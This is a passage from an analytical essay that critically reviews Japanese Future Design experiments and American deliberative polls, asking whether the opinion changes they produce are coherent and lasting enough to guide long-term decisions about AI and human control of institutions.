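Even if role-taking does change how people see the future, choosing B shows only that they are willing to give up money for later generations. Saijo reports a calculation by another researcher, Saito, of how much a group must value later generations to choose B. It assumes that every later generation picks B. If the first group picks A, it gets 3,600 yen and each later generation gets 1,800. If it picks B, every generation gets 2,700. Picking A therefore gains the first group 900 yen and loses each later generation 900. The gain and the losses balance if the group values a benefit to each generation half as much as the same benefit to the generation before. That is a discount factor of 0.5 per generation, or a discount rate of about 2.3% a year if generations last 30 years. Only groups that discount the future less than this would pick B.

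On this reading, the representative raised the groups' discount factor. But someone with a high discount factor can still have a present bias and abandon a plan when the time comes to carry it out. The game can't be used to test for this because each group chooses only once.

None of these experiments reports asking the same people again on a later day. The Kochi students were paid and left within about 90 minutes of arriving. In a related game described in *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, the next generation plays about a week after the present one, but the later players are different people. Mostafizur, Asma and colleagues (2025), including Saijo, study persistence in *Does future design induce people to make a persistent change to sustainable food consumption?*, but a lasting change of diet wouldn't tell us much about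 views on humanity's future.

The game's results on coherence between generations are not encouraging. Kamijo and colleagues publish every group's choice, so we can count how often a group chose differently from the one before it. This happened 6 times out of 20 in the plain chains and 15 times out of 28 in the chains with a representative. Only one of the seven chains with representatives chose B every time, and another went A, B, A, B, A. If each group in these chains had chosen B independently with a probability of 60%, neighbouring groups would have differed 48% of the time, close to the observed 54%. The representatives seem to have made each generation more generous without making it more likely to repeat the previous generation's choice.

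This matters most where one generation's choice is final. Suppose that each generation independently has an 85% chance of choosing B, which is close to the best result in any of these experiments. The chance that every generation chooses B is then only 44% over five generations and 20% over ten. In the game, a single choice of A costs each later group 900 yen. If A meant permanently handing over control of institutions, later generations couldn't undo it, even if they were 85% likely to prefer B.

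Saijo sees the role as an answer to inconsistency between generations. Drawing on work by Kobayashi, he starts from the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should agree on the rules of society without knowing what position in it they will have. People who didn't know which generation they belonged to would agree not to exploit later ones. Once they found out, they would have a reason to break the agreement, and nobody in the future could punish them for it. People representing an imaginary future generation are supposed to speak for those who can't yet speak, and other people's sympathy is supposed to strengthen the representatives' concern for the future. This works only if their concern lasts as long as the temptation to break the agreement, which an experiment that ends after an hour and a half can't show.

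### Successors who might not exist, or might not be human

The players know that another group will follow them, made up of people much like themselves who will also want more money. Whoever represents that group therefore knows exactly whom to speak for and what to ask for.

Some of that certainty is lost if automation displaces people from work. The next generation would still exist and be human, but it might be poorer or much richer, so a representative would first have to work out which policy corresponds to B. The forest experiment is a better guide here than the game. It suggests that role-taking can change people's answers to an open question, but it does not show that the new answers are better for anyone.

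It is also unclear what later people will want if humans are displaced from control. Participants who speak as citizens of 2080 may object to AI courts because they object to them now, but the real citizens of 2080 might be content with them, for good reasons or bad ones. No experiment with the game has tested how well representatives handle this problem, because players in every generation want the same thing.

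Extinction is the hardest outcome to study with this method. Someone who imagines being alive in 2080 has already assumed that humans survive until then, so the role leaves out the outcome that most needs discussing. A bolder version could ask participants to speak as one of the last humans. Or the game could change so that choosing A carried a small chance of ending the chain, with no group to follow. Either version might reduce people's concern, since people who never exist can't object to the choice.

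In *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on unfamiliar successors. They had individuals play a one-round version of the game and varied what players knew about whoever came next. One study divided 1,393 people into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The other asked 1,781 Japanese adults to imagine playing, with future players who were Japanese, Chinese or of unstated nationality.

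| Who plays next | Chose the sustainable option, painting groups | Chose the sustainable option, national groups |
|---|---|---|
| Someone from the player's own group | 58% | 54% |
| Someone whose group is unknown | 49% | 42% |
| Someone from the other group | 41% | 27% |

Players were less willing to give up money for successors who differed from them even in a trivial matter of taste, and the share willing to do so halved when the successors had a different nationality. Players also felt more responsible for successors from their own group, which seems to explain much of the favouritism.

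If a difference in nationality has this much effect, people might give up very little for AI successors. Or they might count an AI that carried on human culture as one of their own, as some successionists do. Researchers could test this with Imada and colleagues' design by telling some players that the next player is an AI system. That would measure how much people would sacrifice for an AI, but someone could be kind to AI systems without wanting them to replace humanity.

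## Future Design in Japanese towns

Yahaba, a town of about 28,000 people in northern Japan, has used Future Design since 2015 to plan its water pipes, public housing and overall policy. Residents have to pay for these plans and live with the results, whereas each player in the laboratory game gave up about 300 yen and was not affected afterward.

### The water charges

Yahaba is best known for getting its residents to accept higher water charges, but residents had first proposed an increase before the town had heard of Future Design. *Using Future Design for Town Planning That Considers Future Generations* (Ichioka, 2026) presents their acceptance as the method's first success, with residents and the town council agreeing amicably to the increase.

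Yahaba's waterworks date from 1966, and the pipes are wearing out. When staff asked people in shopping centres and other public places what they wanted, 954 answered, mostly asking for lower charges and better-tasting water. In January 2009, the town also started regular workshops for "waterworks supporters", residents it paid to learn about the system. They visited the purification plant, compared tap water with mineral water and studied how the cost per person would grow as the population shrank. Yoshioka, the town official who ran the workshops, records in *Yahaba's Future Strategy, Created with Future Generations* (2022) that in March 2012 the supporters proposed adding ¥200 to the charges to build a fund for new pipes.

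A journalist watched a supporters' workshop before the first Future Design session. Japan for Sustainability's *Yahaba Waterworks Supporters Workshop* (2015) reports that the supporters said their own generation must pay its share, and compared the increase to saving up for a new refrigerator. The facilitators had asked them to think 30 or 50 years ahead, but had not asked them to pretend to be anyone else. In *Beginning of Future Design*, Saijo says he learned of the workshops from a 2014 television programme and that they were "not FD itself". His colleague Keishiro Hara, of Osaka University, then contacted Yoshioka.

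The role may still have made the plan more ambitious. In an article for the Japan Economic Foundation, Yoshioka points out that ¥200 would pay for only a few hundred metres of new pipe. The supporters later took the role of residents of 2060 and discussed how to replace the pipes every 70 years, or about 1.4% of the network each year. They also brought up road repairs, which they hadn't mentioned in ordinary workshops. They again proposed higher charges, and the town put an increase into its 2015 water strategy. The administration, council and residents agreed on it in 2018.

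No group of supporters continued without the role of imaginary future people, so we can't tell how much of this they would have come up with anyway after six years of practice. The supporters' willingness to pay more lasted from 2012 to 2018, although new members joined every year. This is encouraging evidence about long-running deliberation, but the role had little to do with it. The supporters were also a small group who had learned a lot about water, and the sources don't report a poll of the residents who had wanted lower charges.

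### The first residents of 2060

The town's first Future Design trial, in 2015, was about its strategy for jobs and population. About 20 residents, aged from their twenties to their eighties, met five times over six months in four groups of five or six. Two groups spoke as themselves and two as people living in 2060. Each present-day group then paired with a future group to negotiate a shared vision.

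The present-day and future groups both wanted to attract companies to Yahaba. The present-day groups wanted jobs for people living there now. The future groups wanted companies that would help local farmers process and sell their produce or help make Yahaba a "healthy town". In general, the present-day groups started from current problems, while the future groups started from the town's strengths or worked backwards from the 2060 they wanted. The groups clashed at first but reached agreement, and the town used residents' picture of 2060 when it drew up its water strategy.

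With only two groups on each side, one or two persuasive people could have produced much of the difference. It is also unclear how much the difference would matter in practice, because a town that wanted jobs and a town that wanted to process its own produce might invite the same food company.

About six months later, interviewers spoke to the residents who had played people of 2060. Yoshioka's article reports that these residents felt "no conflict" between that role and their real position, had enjoyed playing it and still thought about daily life from both points of view. The follow-up was the right length, but it measured whether a way of thinking lasted, not whether any particular view did. A resident could still think about 2060 every day and have changed her mind about what people will need then. The interviews also covered only people who had played the role, so nobody knows whether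 the others had also become more thoughtful about the future. Hara, Kitakaji and colleagues (2019) mention in *Effects of Experiencing the Role of Imaginary Future Generations in Decision-Making* that people who had played the role felt intellectually superior, which could make them reluctant to say that the effect had worn off.

### Present, future, then a decision

Negotiations between present and future groups take a long time, and only half the participants experience the future role. In 2017, Hara and colleagues therefore tried having every participant take both roles in turn. They invited 1,000 people chosen at random from Yahaba's resident register, offered to pay those who came, and took the first 26 who accepted. Two groups discussed public housing in 2050 and two discussed public facilities. The sessions lasted two and a half hours each and were about a month apart.

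In the first session, participants spoke as themselves. In the second, they spoke as people of 2050 and wore festival coats to remind them of the role. The organisers told them to argue for the interests of people living then, not for their own or their families'. In the third session, the groups could take any viewpoint, but they had to make a final proposal, explain their reasons and give advice to the next generation. This last requirement comes from the experiment in Nepal in which groups had to explain their choices.

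| Group | Speaking as themselves | Speaking as people of 2050 | Final proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, housing | Rebuild homes in order of need | Consolidate and renovate existing homes | Shared housing for all ages, with childcare |
| B, housing | Attractive homes with separate wings for young and old | Housing as a safety net, linked to the local community | Durable homes for single elderly and vulnerable people |
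| C, facilities | Give each building several uses and bring in private shops | The same, with more emphasis on health | Facilities that promote health, convenience and profit |
| D, facilities | Make existing buildings easier to use | Safer roads and a more convenient town hall | Let neighbouring towns use the facilities, to raise money |

Group B kept the idea of a safety net that its members had developed while playing the role of people in 2050, but Group A seems to have dropped its plan to consolidate homes. The groups also imagined very different futures. Group D expected the population to grow and ended by telling the next generation that the town would be fine as before, while Groups A and C expected much of the town to empty out. A group's advice to people in 2050 therefore depended partly on the future it imagined.

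Participants also rated 33 statements from 1 to 5 after each session. Sixteen were about how the generations are related, nine about Yahaba and eight about what matters in making policy. The researchers discuss four statements on which ratings changed. They describe the effects as marginally significant, which usually means that chance would produce a change that large up to one time in ten. With 33 statements, we would expect about three such changes even if the sessions had no effect. Ratings of the policy statements did not change detectably.

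One of the four was "Yahaba will probably be a comfortable place to live in 2050". Its average rating rose from 3.72 to 4.00 and then to 4.22. The researchers regard this as a positive attitude, but Saijo lists excessive optimism about the future among the human failings that led him to Future Design. Someone who becomes more confident about the future may see less need to make sacrifices now.

Another was that "the people of today" are responsible for the problems under discussion. Agreement rose from 3.25 in the second session to 4.00 in the third, which the researchers interpret as a stronger sense of responsibility. But participants who had just spent an evening as citizens of 2050 might have taken "today" to mean 2050 and reasonably blamed earlier people. The researchers report no significant change between the first session, before anyone had taken the role, and the third, so participants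 may have returned to their original view.

Everyone went through the sessions in the same order, so any real change could have come from the role, from learning more about the town's buildings or from talking to the same people for a third time. Six of the 26 participants had dropped out by the last session, and the averages appear to include whoever answered each time.

### Two viewpoints in one person

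The main finding from 2017 is what the researchers call "viewpoint sharing". After the third session, they asked participants how far they had thought from the viewpoint of people living now and from that of future generations. People who scored high on one tended to score high on the other, with a correlation of 0.52, and 14 of the 20 people who answered gave both the same rating. The researchers conclude that the two viewpoints coexisted within individuals, since competing viewpoints should have produced a negative correlation.

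With only 20 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, as the contradictory answers about slowing AI showed, and that tendency alone would produce a positive correlation. The participants answered these two questions only once. They may have thought about both generations from the start, as the water supporters did before they had played a role.

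The researchers also divided participants by how strongly they agreed that they had taken both viewpoints. The four highest scorers felt more responsible for future people than the six lowest scorers, and were more confident that the future generation would accept their conclusions. This fits the theory that taking both viewpoints makes people care more about future people, but the same pattern could appear if the four highest scorers tended to agree with survey statements in general.

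Even if the finding is right and the residents of Yahaba did come to hold both viewpoints, their preferences would be coherent only if they also had a stable way to choose when the two conflicted. Pettigrew's weights for different selves would provide one. But the finding doesn't show how much weight residents give each viewpoint, or whether they would weight them the same way next year.

Holding both viewpoints could even make someone less consistent. Suppose a resident discounts the future steadily, with a factor of 0.5 per period. After playing a citizen of 2050, she also sees the case for a factor of 0.95, and she averages what each option is worth from the two viewpoints. She now chooses exactly like the pair of people with those discount factors, who planned to wait for the larger benefit and then took the smaller one. The exercise has made her care more about the future, but she was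 previously consistent and now makes plans that she won't keep. The researchers didn't test for this. She could avoid it by settling on a single discount factor, but feeling "no conflict" wouldn't show that she had.

Participants may also have felt no conflict because the questions didn't involve a trade-off. People can easily want housing that is good both now and in 2050. A better test would ask participants to make a trade-off, such as accepting higher rents now for homes that last twice as long. They would answer as themselves, then as citizens of 2050, and then say what they would actually choose and why. If a participant gave the same final answer a year later, the two viewpoints would look like parts of one considered view. If the answer depended on which role she had played most recently, she would have two unreconciled views.

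The viewpoints could be much further apart on AI courts. A participant might reject AI courts when answering as herself, but accept them when answering as a citizen of 2080 who has never known any other kind. Both answers could be sincere, and a government would still have to ask her which one she wanted it to act on.

### From a workshop to the town's main plan

In 2019, Yahaba used the method for its comprehensive plan, the document that guides all its other policies. Officials first had to persuade a committee of residents and local organisations to approve this use. They showed the committee a video of earlier participants describing how the role had changed them, and let members try a short session. Eleven members then joined the residents' workshops, which had 25 participants. If the 25 included these eleven, nearly half were already involved in planning the town's future.

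The group met six times between June and August. Many people arrived with something to say, and officials thought they would be unable to say it if they had to speak as future residents straight away, so the group began with the town's present needs and its history. Participants then spoke as future residents and produced 110 proposals for the people of 2019. Officials set aside 44 as too detailed for the plan. They adopted 55 of the other 66, taking participants' votes into account and leaving out proposals that were impractical or depended on outside events.

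This is far more influence than most workshops have, but officials had already judged the 55 proposals feasible, and the figure counts what went into the plan, not what the town later did. The officials didn't try to merge the groups' pictures of the future. Ichioka reports that they worried each picture depended on who happened to be in the group, and that a combination might not be convincing as a vision for the whole town. They thought individual proposals were safer because these didn't depend on any single picture. This may have been sensible, but it means the plan lists measures that residents liked rather than describing one future they had agreed on.

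The workshops changed at least one policy. Most of the inns at Yahaba's hot spring had closed, and some people thought the town should scale it back or give it up. Participants argued that future residents would be the ones who needed it. The new plan was to revive the whole area by linking the spring with a campsite, a park and other attractions. People in 2060 may be grateful for this, or it may show that residents can cite future needs to justify keeping something they like now.

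The method hasn't stopped the town from making overly optimistic population plans either. Its previous plan, adopted before the 2019 workshops, envisaged growth from 27,134 people in 2016 to 30,000 in 2023 (Yahaba town, 2024), but the population was 26,200 by April 2024. Residents again spoke as future people in 2023 for the current plan, which envisages 30,000 by 2031.

Yahaba has done more to keep using the method than to bind itself to the results. The mayor declared it a "Future Design Town" in 2018, and the town set up an office for future strategy the next year. In 2024, officials drafted an ordinance that would have required the town and its residents to consider future generations, with a council of up to ten people to advise on policy. They wanted it because the town had no way to resist popular wishes that would harm later residents. The ordinance would have been a mild form of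 what Strotz called precommitment. Officials put the draft to the mayor, but it didn't go to the town council that September. One comment was that it was too specific for an ordinance. Ichioka reports that the town now hopes to make the method permanent through guidelines, which a later administration could presumably drop more easily than an ordinance.

### Research and technology

Outside town planning, companies and laboratories have used the method to decide which technologies to develop. These cases are the closest to decisions about AI because the participants can influence whether a technology exists and what it is for. The University of Osaka's *Future Design Practices* describes 33 cases from government, industry and education. In one, employees of Organo, a water engineering company, spent three years from 2019 planning its research from the viewpoint of people living in the future.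 According to the university, this changed how they judged research, and the company still uses the method to train staff and develop new business.

In 2019 and 2020, materials scientists at the university used the role to assess a hydrothermal technology from their own field. They found that its value compared with other technologies, and the conditions for introducing it, depended on the future society they had imagined. This would be a much bigger problem with AI. Engineers can probably agree on roughly what hydrothermal equipment will do in 2050, but a group discussing AI might imagine anything from better medical software to a world where humans no longer make important decisions. Its advice to the present would depend on which future it imagined.

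Organisers could give every group the same set of futures to discuss. In 2022, officials in Suita, a city near Osaka, used computer simulations of how electric cars and solar power might spread when planning for carbon neutrality. Ichioka warns that too much information in advance can steer participants, but with AI the greater danger may be that each group answers a different question.

None of the university's 33 cases has AI as its main subject. The closest is a 2024 programme run with the technology company NEC, in which employees of nine companies, local officials and students discussed the role of digital technology in 2050. They considered how it could help with disasters, climate change and healthcare, rather than whether it should replace people.

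Displacement from work came up briefly in a 2023 meeting about energy. Officials, energy specialists and researchers, speaking as people of the future, suggested that technology would allow a three-hour working day and that people could spend the extra time looking after the environment. This is a favourable picture of displacement because it assumes that people would still have an income and a say in how society runs. Participants in a deliberation about AI would need to examine that assumption.

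Newer trials use the method in more places and with better information. In 2025, Kansai Electric Power began using it to plan the region's energy system for 2060, and Yahaba used it for tourism. In Hamburg in 2026, politicians, campaigners, residents' groups and city officials discussed how to adapt a neighbourhood to heat. They spoke first as themselves and then as people of 2050, and in a third workshop they saw computer models of what their proposals would do. Using models this way is promising because participants can learn that a measure they recommended as people of 2050 wouldn't have worked. The university lists its publications on all three trials as in preparation.

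### The advocates' replies

The people who developed Future Design have also done most of the research on it. The 2017 study's co-authors included Saijo, who founded the method, and Yoshioka, whose town was using it. They wrote the questionnaire around the changes they expected the role to produce, and town staff led the discussions. The researchers standardised what the facilitators said and used software to analyse participants' written answers, so that they couldn't pick out only the remarks they liked. These precautions help with the analysis, but they don't make up for the lack of a comparison group that met three times without playing the role.

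Advocates can cite laboratory experiments for comparisons of that kind, but in those experiments the effect of a single representative mostly disappeared outside Japan. Advocates have also begun to answer the complaint about small numbers. *Thinking from the perspective of imaginary future generations changes the public perception* (Fuchigami, Ikenaga and Kuroda, 2025) reports a large survey on water infrastructure. The university's list describes a survey on this subject of 2,000 randomly selected households in Suita. Such a survey can reach people who wouldn't attend a three-evening workshop, but it tests the effect of imagining the future without discussion. *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply* (Hara, Ikenaga and Arai, 2025) examines discussion among officials. The university reports that taking the role of future people made Suita's water staff more aware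 of a crisis and changed their priorities.

More participants would help only if organisers also recruited them differently. In Yahaba's 2017 study, 18 of the 26 participants were women, while 18 of the 25 in the 2019 workshops were men. Both groups were willing to spend several sessions discussing local policy. The findings also conflict on whether people's response to the role depends on their critical thinking. It did in Saijo's exercise on public finances, but in Suita's 2019 environmental workshops, the role seemed to increase people's sense of crisis regardless of their critical-thinking scores.

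The University of Osaka says it has deliberately not promoted a general manual, because it prefers to adapt the method to each problem. This is reasonable for a town that wants a useful workshop. But when the subject, target year, order of roles and questionnaire all change between trials, researchers can't easily tell why the results differ.

There is even less evidence that views last. Apart from the six-month interviews in Yahaba, the university's list reports a continuing change in participants' views in only one case, at a plating company whose employees saw the firm and its technology differently after the workshops. In 2019, Yoshioka wrote that people keep the new perspective in their everyday lives. By 2022, Yoshioka's list of remaining work included finding ways for people to keep thinking as future residents.

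Carrying out the results of deliberation is a separate difficulty. Fumita (2025), in *Drawing the Town from the Present and the Future*, an account of the method in the small southern town of Kijo, lists putting ideas into practice and continuing to use the method as problems. The School of International Futures' *The Promise of Future Design* praises the dialogue between generations but says that towns still need ways to turn it into policy.

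The records from the three-step procedure would make a longer follow-up possible. In 2017, each group recorded its proposal, its reasons and its advice to later people. Researchers could ask the same residents to choose again without seeing their old proposals, then show them their old reasons and ask whether they still found them convincing. They could put the same questions to residents who never took part. In 2050, someone could also ask Yahaba's residents whether the imagined future citizens had represented their views.

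## Deliberative Polls and how long their effects last

Yahaba had no comparison group, so nobody knows how its residents' views would have changed without the workshops. Deliberative Polls usually have one, and in several cases researchers have followed up with participants months later. In the best-documented case, most of the change in policy views had disappeared after ten months, although participants still took part in politics differently from the comparison group.

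### How a Deliberative Poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, is one of the method's main developers and has co-written much of the research on it. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a national poll called America in One Room. Its briefing materials gave arguments for and against 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and were checked by an advisory committee of people with different political views. The research organisation NORC recruited a random sample of 526 registered American voters and surveyed them before they had seen any of the materials. Of these voters, 523 completed the event.

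In September 2019, the voters spent a long weekend in Dallas. They discussed the proposals in groups of about 13, led by moderators trained not to reveal their own views. Each group agreed on questions to put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Before going home, participants answered the first survey again, rating each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

The groups didn't have to reach agreement, and everyone answered in private. This should weaken the bandwagon effect that may have made the groups in Rennes look so patient. It can't remove the effect completely, because after three days people have a good idea of what the rest of their group thinks.

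NORC also recruited a control group of 844 voters, who answered the same questions at about the same times but received no briefing and joined no discussions. Suppose support for a proposal rises ten points among participants. Some of the increase could come from that week's news, or from people thinking harder about the proposal because a survey had asked about it. Both would affect the control group too, so if its support rises six points, the event probably accounts for only the other four.

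The comparison with a control group is especially important for people who start with extreme views. Someone who first answers 10 can only stay there or go down, so random variation alone will make the most enthusiastic people look more moderate the second time. Researchers can use the control group to estimate the size of this effect.

A control group can't show which part of the weekend had an effect. Participants got information, conversation, access to experts and the experience of being chosen for a national event. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all, which suggests that discussion matters. The comparison also depends on the two groups being alike at the start, and in America in One Room they weren't entirely.

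### What changed in Dallas

Some opinions changed a great deal over the weekend. Among Republicans, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%, and support for a government savings bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21%.

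Democrats and Republicans had been sharply divided on 26 of the 47 proposals, and their average ratings moved closer together on 22 of those. The control group hardly changed. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party, by 13 points on a 100-point scale among Democrats and 14 among Republicans.

Participants probably changed their views because they heard something they found convincing, such as how much the savings bonds would cost. Republican support for the bonds was already low and fell further, from 15% to 5%. Republican support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 23% to 62%, and Democratic support rose from 66% to 88%. If participants had only been compromising, the two parties would have moved in opposite directions on these proposals.

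### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again in July 2020 (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). They combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table gives participants' average scores, and the last column shows how much of the weekend's change remained.

| Subject | Before | Just after | Ten months later | Change remaining |
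|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

Health care is the exception, but the initial change there was small. The pandemic had also begun by July 2020 and could have changed people's views on health care without any deliberation.

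Even the third that remained overall may not have been caused by the event. When Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group over the same ten months, the lasting effect on policy views seemed to disappear. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL), says the remaining differences from the control group were still significant, but the paper it summarises contradicts this. The warmth towards the other party had mostly gone too, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022).

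Fishkin and colleagues don't think this undermines the method. They see a Deliberative Poll as a way to find out what the public would recommend while the arguments are fresh, and they expect memories to fade once people go back to their usual friends and news. This is a good defence if a government will make a single decision soon after the poll, but it is less convincing for a law that protects human control of institutions for decades, because the law would need voters' support long after they had forgotten the arguments for it.

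It also matters why people went back to their old views. They may have forgotten the arguments, or they may have thought again and decided that they had changed their views too much over the weekend. Researchers could test this by inviting some participants back after a year and giving them the same briefing. If most quickly returned to the views they held when they left Dallas, they had probably just forgotten the arguments. If they read the arguments again and weren't persuaded, their views at the end of the weekend were less considered than they looked.

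### The votes a year later

Participants differed from the control group far more in how they planned to vote than in their policy views. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points. In the control group, the figures were 44.6% and 40.8%, a gap of 4 points.

Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". They argue that the weekend convinced people their political opinions were worth listening to, so they followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and voted more in line with their policy views. Some of the evidence for this is good. Ten months after the weekend, participants were more likely than the control group to know which party controlled each house of Congress. Their knowledge of this hadn't improved by the end of the weekend, so they must have learned it afterwards.

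The difference in voting is harder to attribute to deliberation, because the groups already differed in party before anyone went to Dallas. When the study began, the participants who later answered in October 2020 included about 3 points more Democrats and 5 points fewer Republicans than the control group members who did. If everyone voted for their own party, this would account for about 8 of the 24 points by which the two gaps differ. Fishkin and colleagues show that differences between the groups stayed about the same from one survey to the next, and conclude that people dropping out can't explain the result. That doesn't rule out an effect from differences that were there from the start.

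Fishkin and colleagues also used the control group to predict how each participant would vote, given their party, policy score, earlier opinion of both candidates and other characteristics. Most predictions were accurate, but participants with policy scores between 3 and 5 were more likely to choose Biden than predicted. So part of the difference seems to have come from something that happened after the first survey.

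To find out whether the civic awakening explains the effect, they used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular step. Suppose the event raises the share of people who follow the campaign closely by 10 percentage points, and following it closely makes a person 20 points more likely to vote. The event then raises turnout by 2 points through this step.

Attention to the campaign, people's confidence in their opinions and political knowledge each helped to explain whether people intended to vote, but none significantly explained the intention to vote for Biden. The shift to the left over the weekend did significantly explain it, but added only about 2 points to his support across the whole sample and about 6 points among people with scores between 3 and 5. His support was 15 points higher among participants than in the control group, so most of the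 difference remains unexplained.

Even these estimates assume that nothing else affected both the step and the vote. Someone who was already losing patience with Trump in 2019 might have moved left in Dallas and then voted for Biden, without the move causing the vote. The mediation analysis controlled for people's party and policy views but not for their earlier opinions of the candidates.

The evidence on turnout is also weaker than it first appears. About 91% of participants named one of the two main candidates, compared with 85% of the control group. But the share who said they wouldn't vote, or would choose someone else, was almost the same in both groups (5.2% and 4.8%). The gap arose because more people in the control group were undecided or didn't answer. Participants may have been more likely to vote, or they may just have made up their minds sooner.

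Participants also do not seem to have acted on the views they reached by deliberating. Their votes matched their policy scores more closely than the control group's did, but this difference was largest for the scores from July 2020, after most people had gone back to their old views, and smallest for the scores from the end of the weekend.

The weekend probably did make some people more interested in politics. This could help a public that has to reconsider its decisions about AI every few years, because interested people are more likely to notice when something goes wrong. But being more interested wouldn't give them a settled view about what to do. Deliberation might not even be the cause, since being chosen for a national event could make anyone pay more attention to politics. A second comparison group that spent a similar weekend discussing something unrelated to politics would help test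 this.

### Three months after a poll on elections

Another poll in the same series seems to have had more lasting effects. In June 2023, a national sample met online to discuss reforms to the American political system (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Results of America in One Room*). The software that ran the small-group video discussions limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts people who haven't spoken and lets the group decide when to move on (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*). About three months later, the lab surveyed more than 500 participants and a control group again and published the results in *America in One Room*.

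| Statement | Before | Just after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore felons' voting rights on release | 50% | 65% | 58% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% |
| Check a random sample of ballots after each election | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Make chief electoral officers non-partisan | 49% | 54% | 54% |
| "I have opinions about politics that are worth listening to" | 65% | 75% | 74% |

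A little over half of the change remained on the first two proposals, and all of it remained on the next two. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab concludes that changes of opinion about elections largely persist. But it reports only the changes in policy views that were still significant relative to the control group after three months. This leaves out any that had faded by then, so the results can't show what share of changes lasted.

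The two polls could also have measured the same gradual fading at different times. If half of a change remains after three months and the rest keeps fading at the same rate, about a tenth will be left after ten months. That is a little less than what remained in 2020 on the economy and foreign policy. Changes in views may fade quickly at first and then level off, but researchers would need to survey the same people several times to find out.

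People's confidence in their own opinions hardly fell, but support dropped back for most of the reforms that had gained about ten points. This fits the 2020 finding that deliberation affects people's interest in politics for longer than it affects their views on policy.

### How a steady average can hide unsteady people

All these figures are group averages, and like the totals in Pew's surveys, they can hide changes in individual opinions. In this invented example, four people rate nuclear power from −5 (strongly opposed) to +5 (strongly supportive).

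| Person | End of the event | Eight months later |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +4 | −1 |
| Ben | +2 | +4 |
| Carla | −1 | −3 |
| Dev | −3 | +2 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Between the two dates, Ana goes from strong support for nuclear power to mild opposition, and Dev moves the other way. Half of the group supports nuclear power on both dates, and the average and spread of ratings are exactly the same, so someone reporting on the group as a whole would conclude that its view had lasted.

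Something similar happened with a one-day event about energy in Boise, Idaho, in April 2009, which Hall, Wilson and Newman studied in *Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll* (2011). They surveyed 61 participants before and after the event and interviewed 44 of them eight to ten months later. They counted a change as substantive if a person switched between support and opposition, formed a view after being neutral, or became neutral.

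| Energy source | Average before | Average just after | Substantive change during the event | Substantive change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 0.0 | 0.1 | 30% | 39% |
| Hydropower | 2.8 | 2.9 | 24% | 17% |
| Nuclear power | 1.8 | 1.1 | 21% | 13% |
| Renewables | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5% | 5% |
| Conservation | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2% | 8% |

Average views barely changed during the event, apart from a fall in support for nuclear power. Yet up to 30% of people changed their views substantively, and on fossil fuels even more did so in the following months. If the event had helped people settle their opinions, we would expect fewer changes afterwards than during it. Hall and colleagues found almost as many, and concluded that participation hadn't made attitudes more stable.

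The differences between energy sources may be poor evidence of how firmly people held their views. Someone who rates fossil fuels at +1 only has to change their answer by two points to give a negative rating, while someone who rates renewables at +4 would have to change it by at least five. People whose answers varied equally on both questions would therefore look much less stable on fossil fuels.

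The study doesn't compare these changes with a control group's, so much of the change in Idaho could be the random switching that Jenke and King found. Some participants may also have had good reasons to change their views, since they mentioned installing solar panels, travelling to Germany and following local plans for nuclear plants. About a third had studied or worked in energy or a related field, so the group wasn't typical of the public.

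Other follow-ups that Hall and colleagues cite had mixed results. In one, the views of participants in a Danish poll about the euro had changed more after three months than immediately after the event. In another, people who had turned strongly against a waste incinerator had moved back towards their old opinions nine months later. A view about AI courts might not last even if views on other subjects did.

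### Does changing places mean thinking again?

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, developed a way to measure changes that averages don't show. They rank participants by how strongly they support a proposal, before and after deliberation, and measure how much the ranking changes. They call this reordering "opinion mixing".

Their measure, Kendall's τ, compares people in pairs. In the invented example, Ana supported nuclear power more than Dev did at the end of the event but less eight months later, so this pair changed order. τ is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that change it. It equals 1 if everyone keeps their place, even if the whole group becomes more supportive. Three of the six pairs in the example keep their order and three change, so τ is 0.

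Goyal and colleagues applied this to two large online polls, one about the Metaverse (6,342 participants in 32 countries) and one about generative AI (1,529 participants in four countries). Participants changed places more than the control group did on 69 of 71 questions in the Metaverse poll and 41 of 44 in the AI poll, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Deliberation had a small effect, and most of the changes in order would have happened without it. On the median question in the first poll, τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group, who only answered the survey twice. This means about 38% of pairs changed order among participants, compared with 35% in the control group. In the second poll, the figures were about 34% and 31%.

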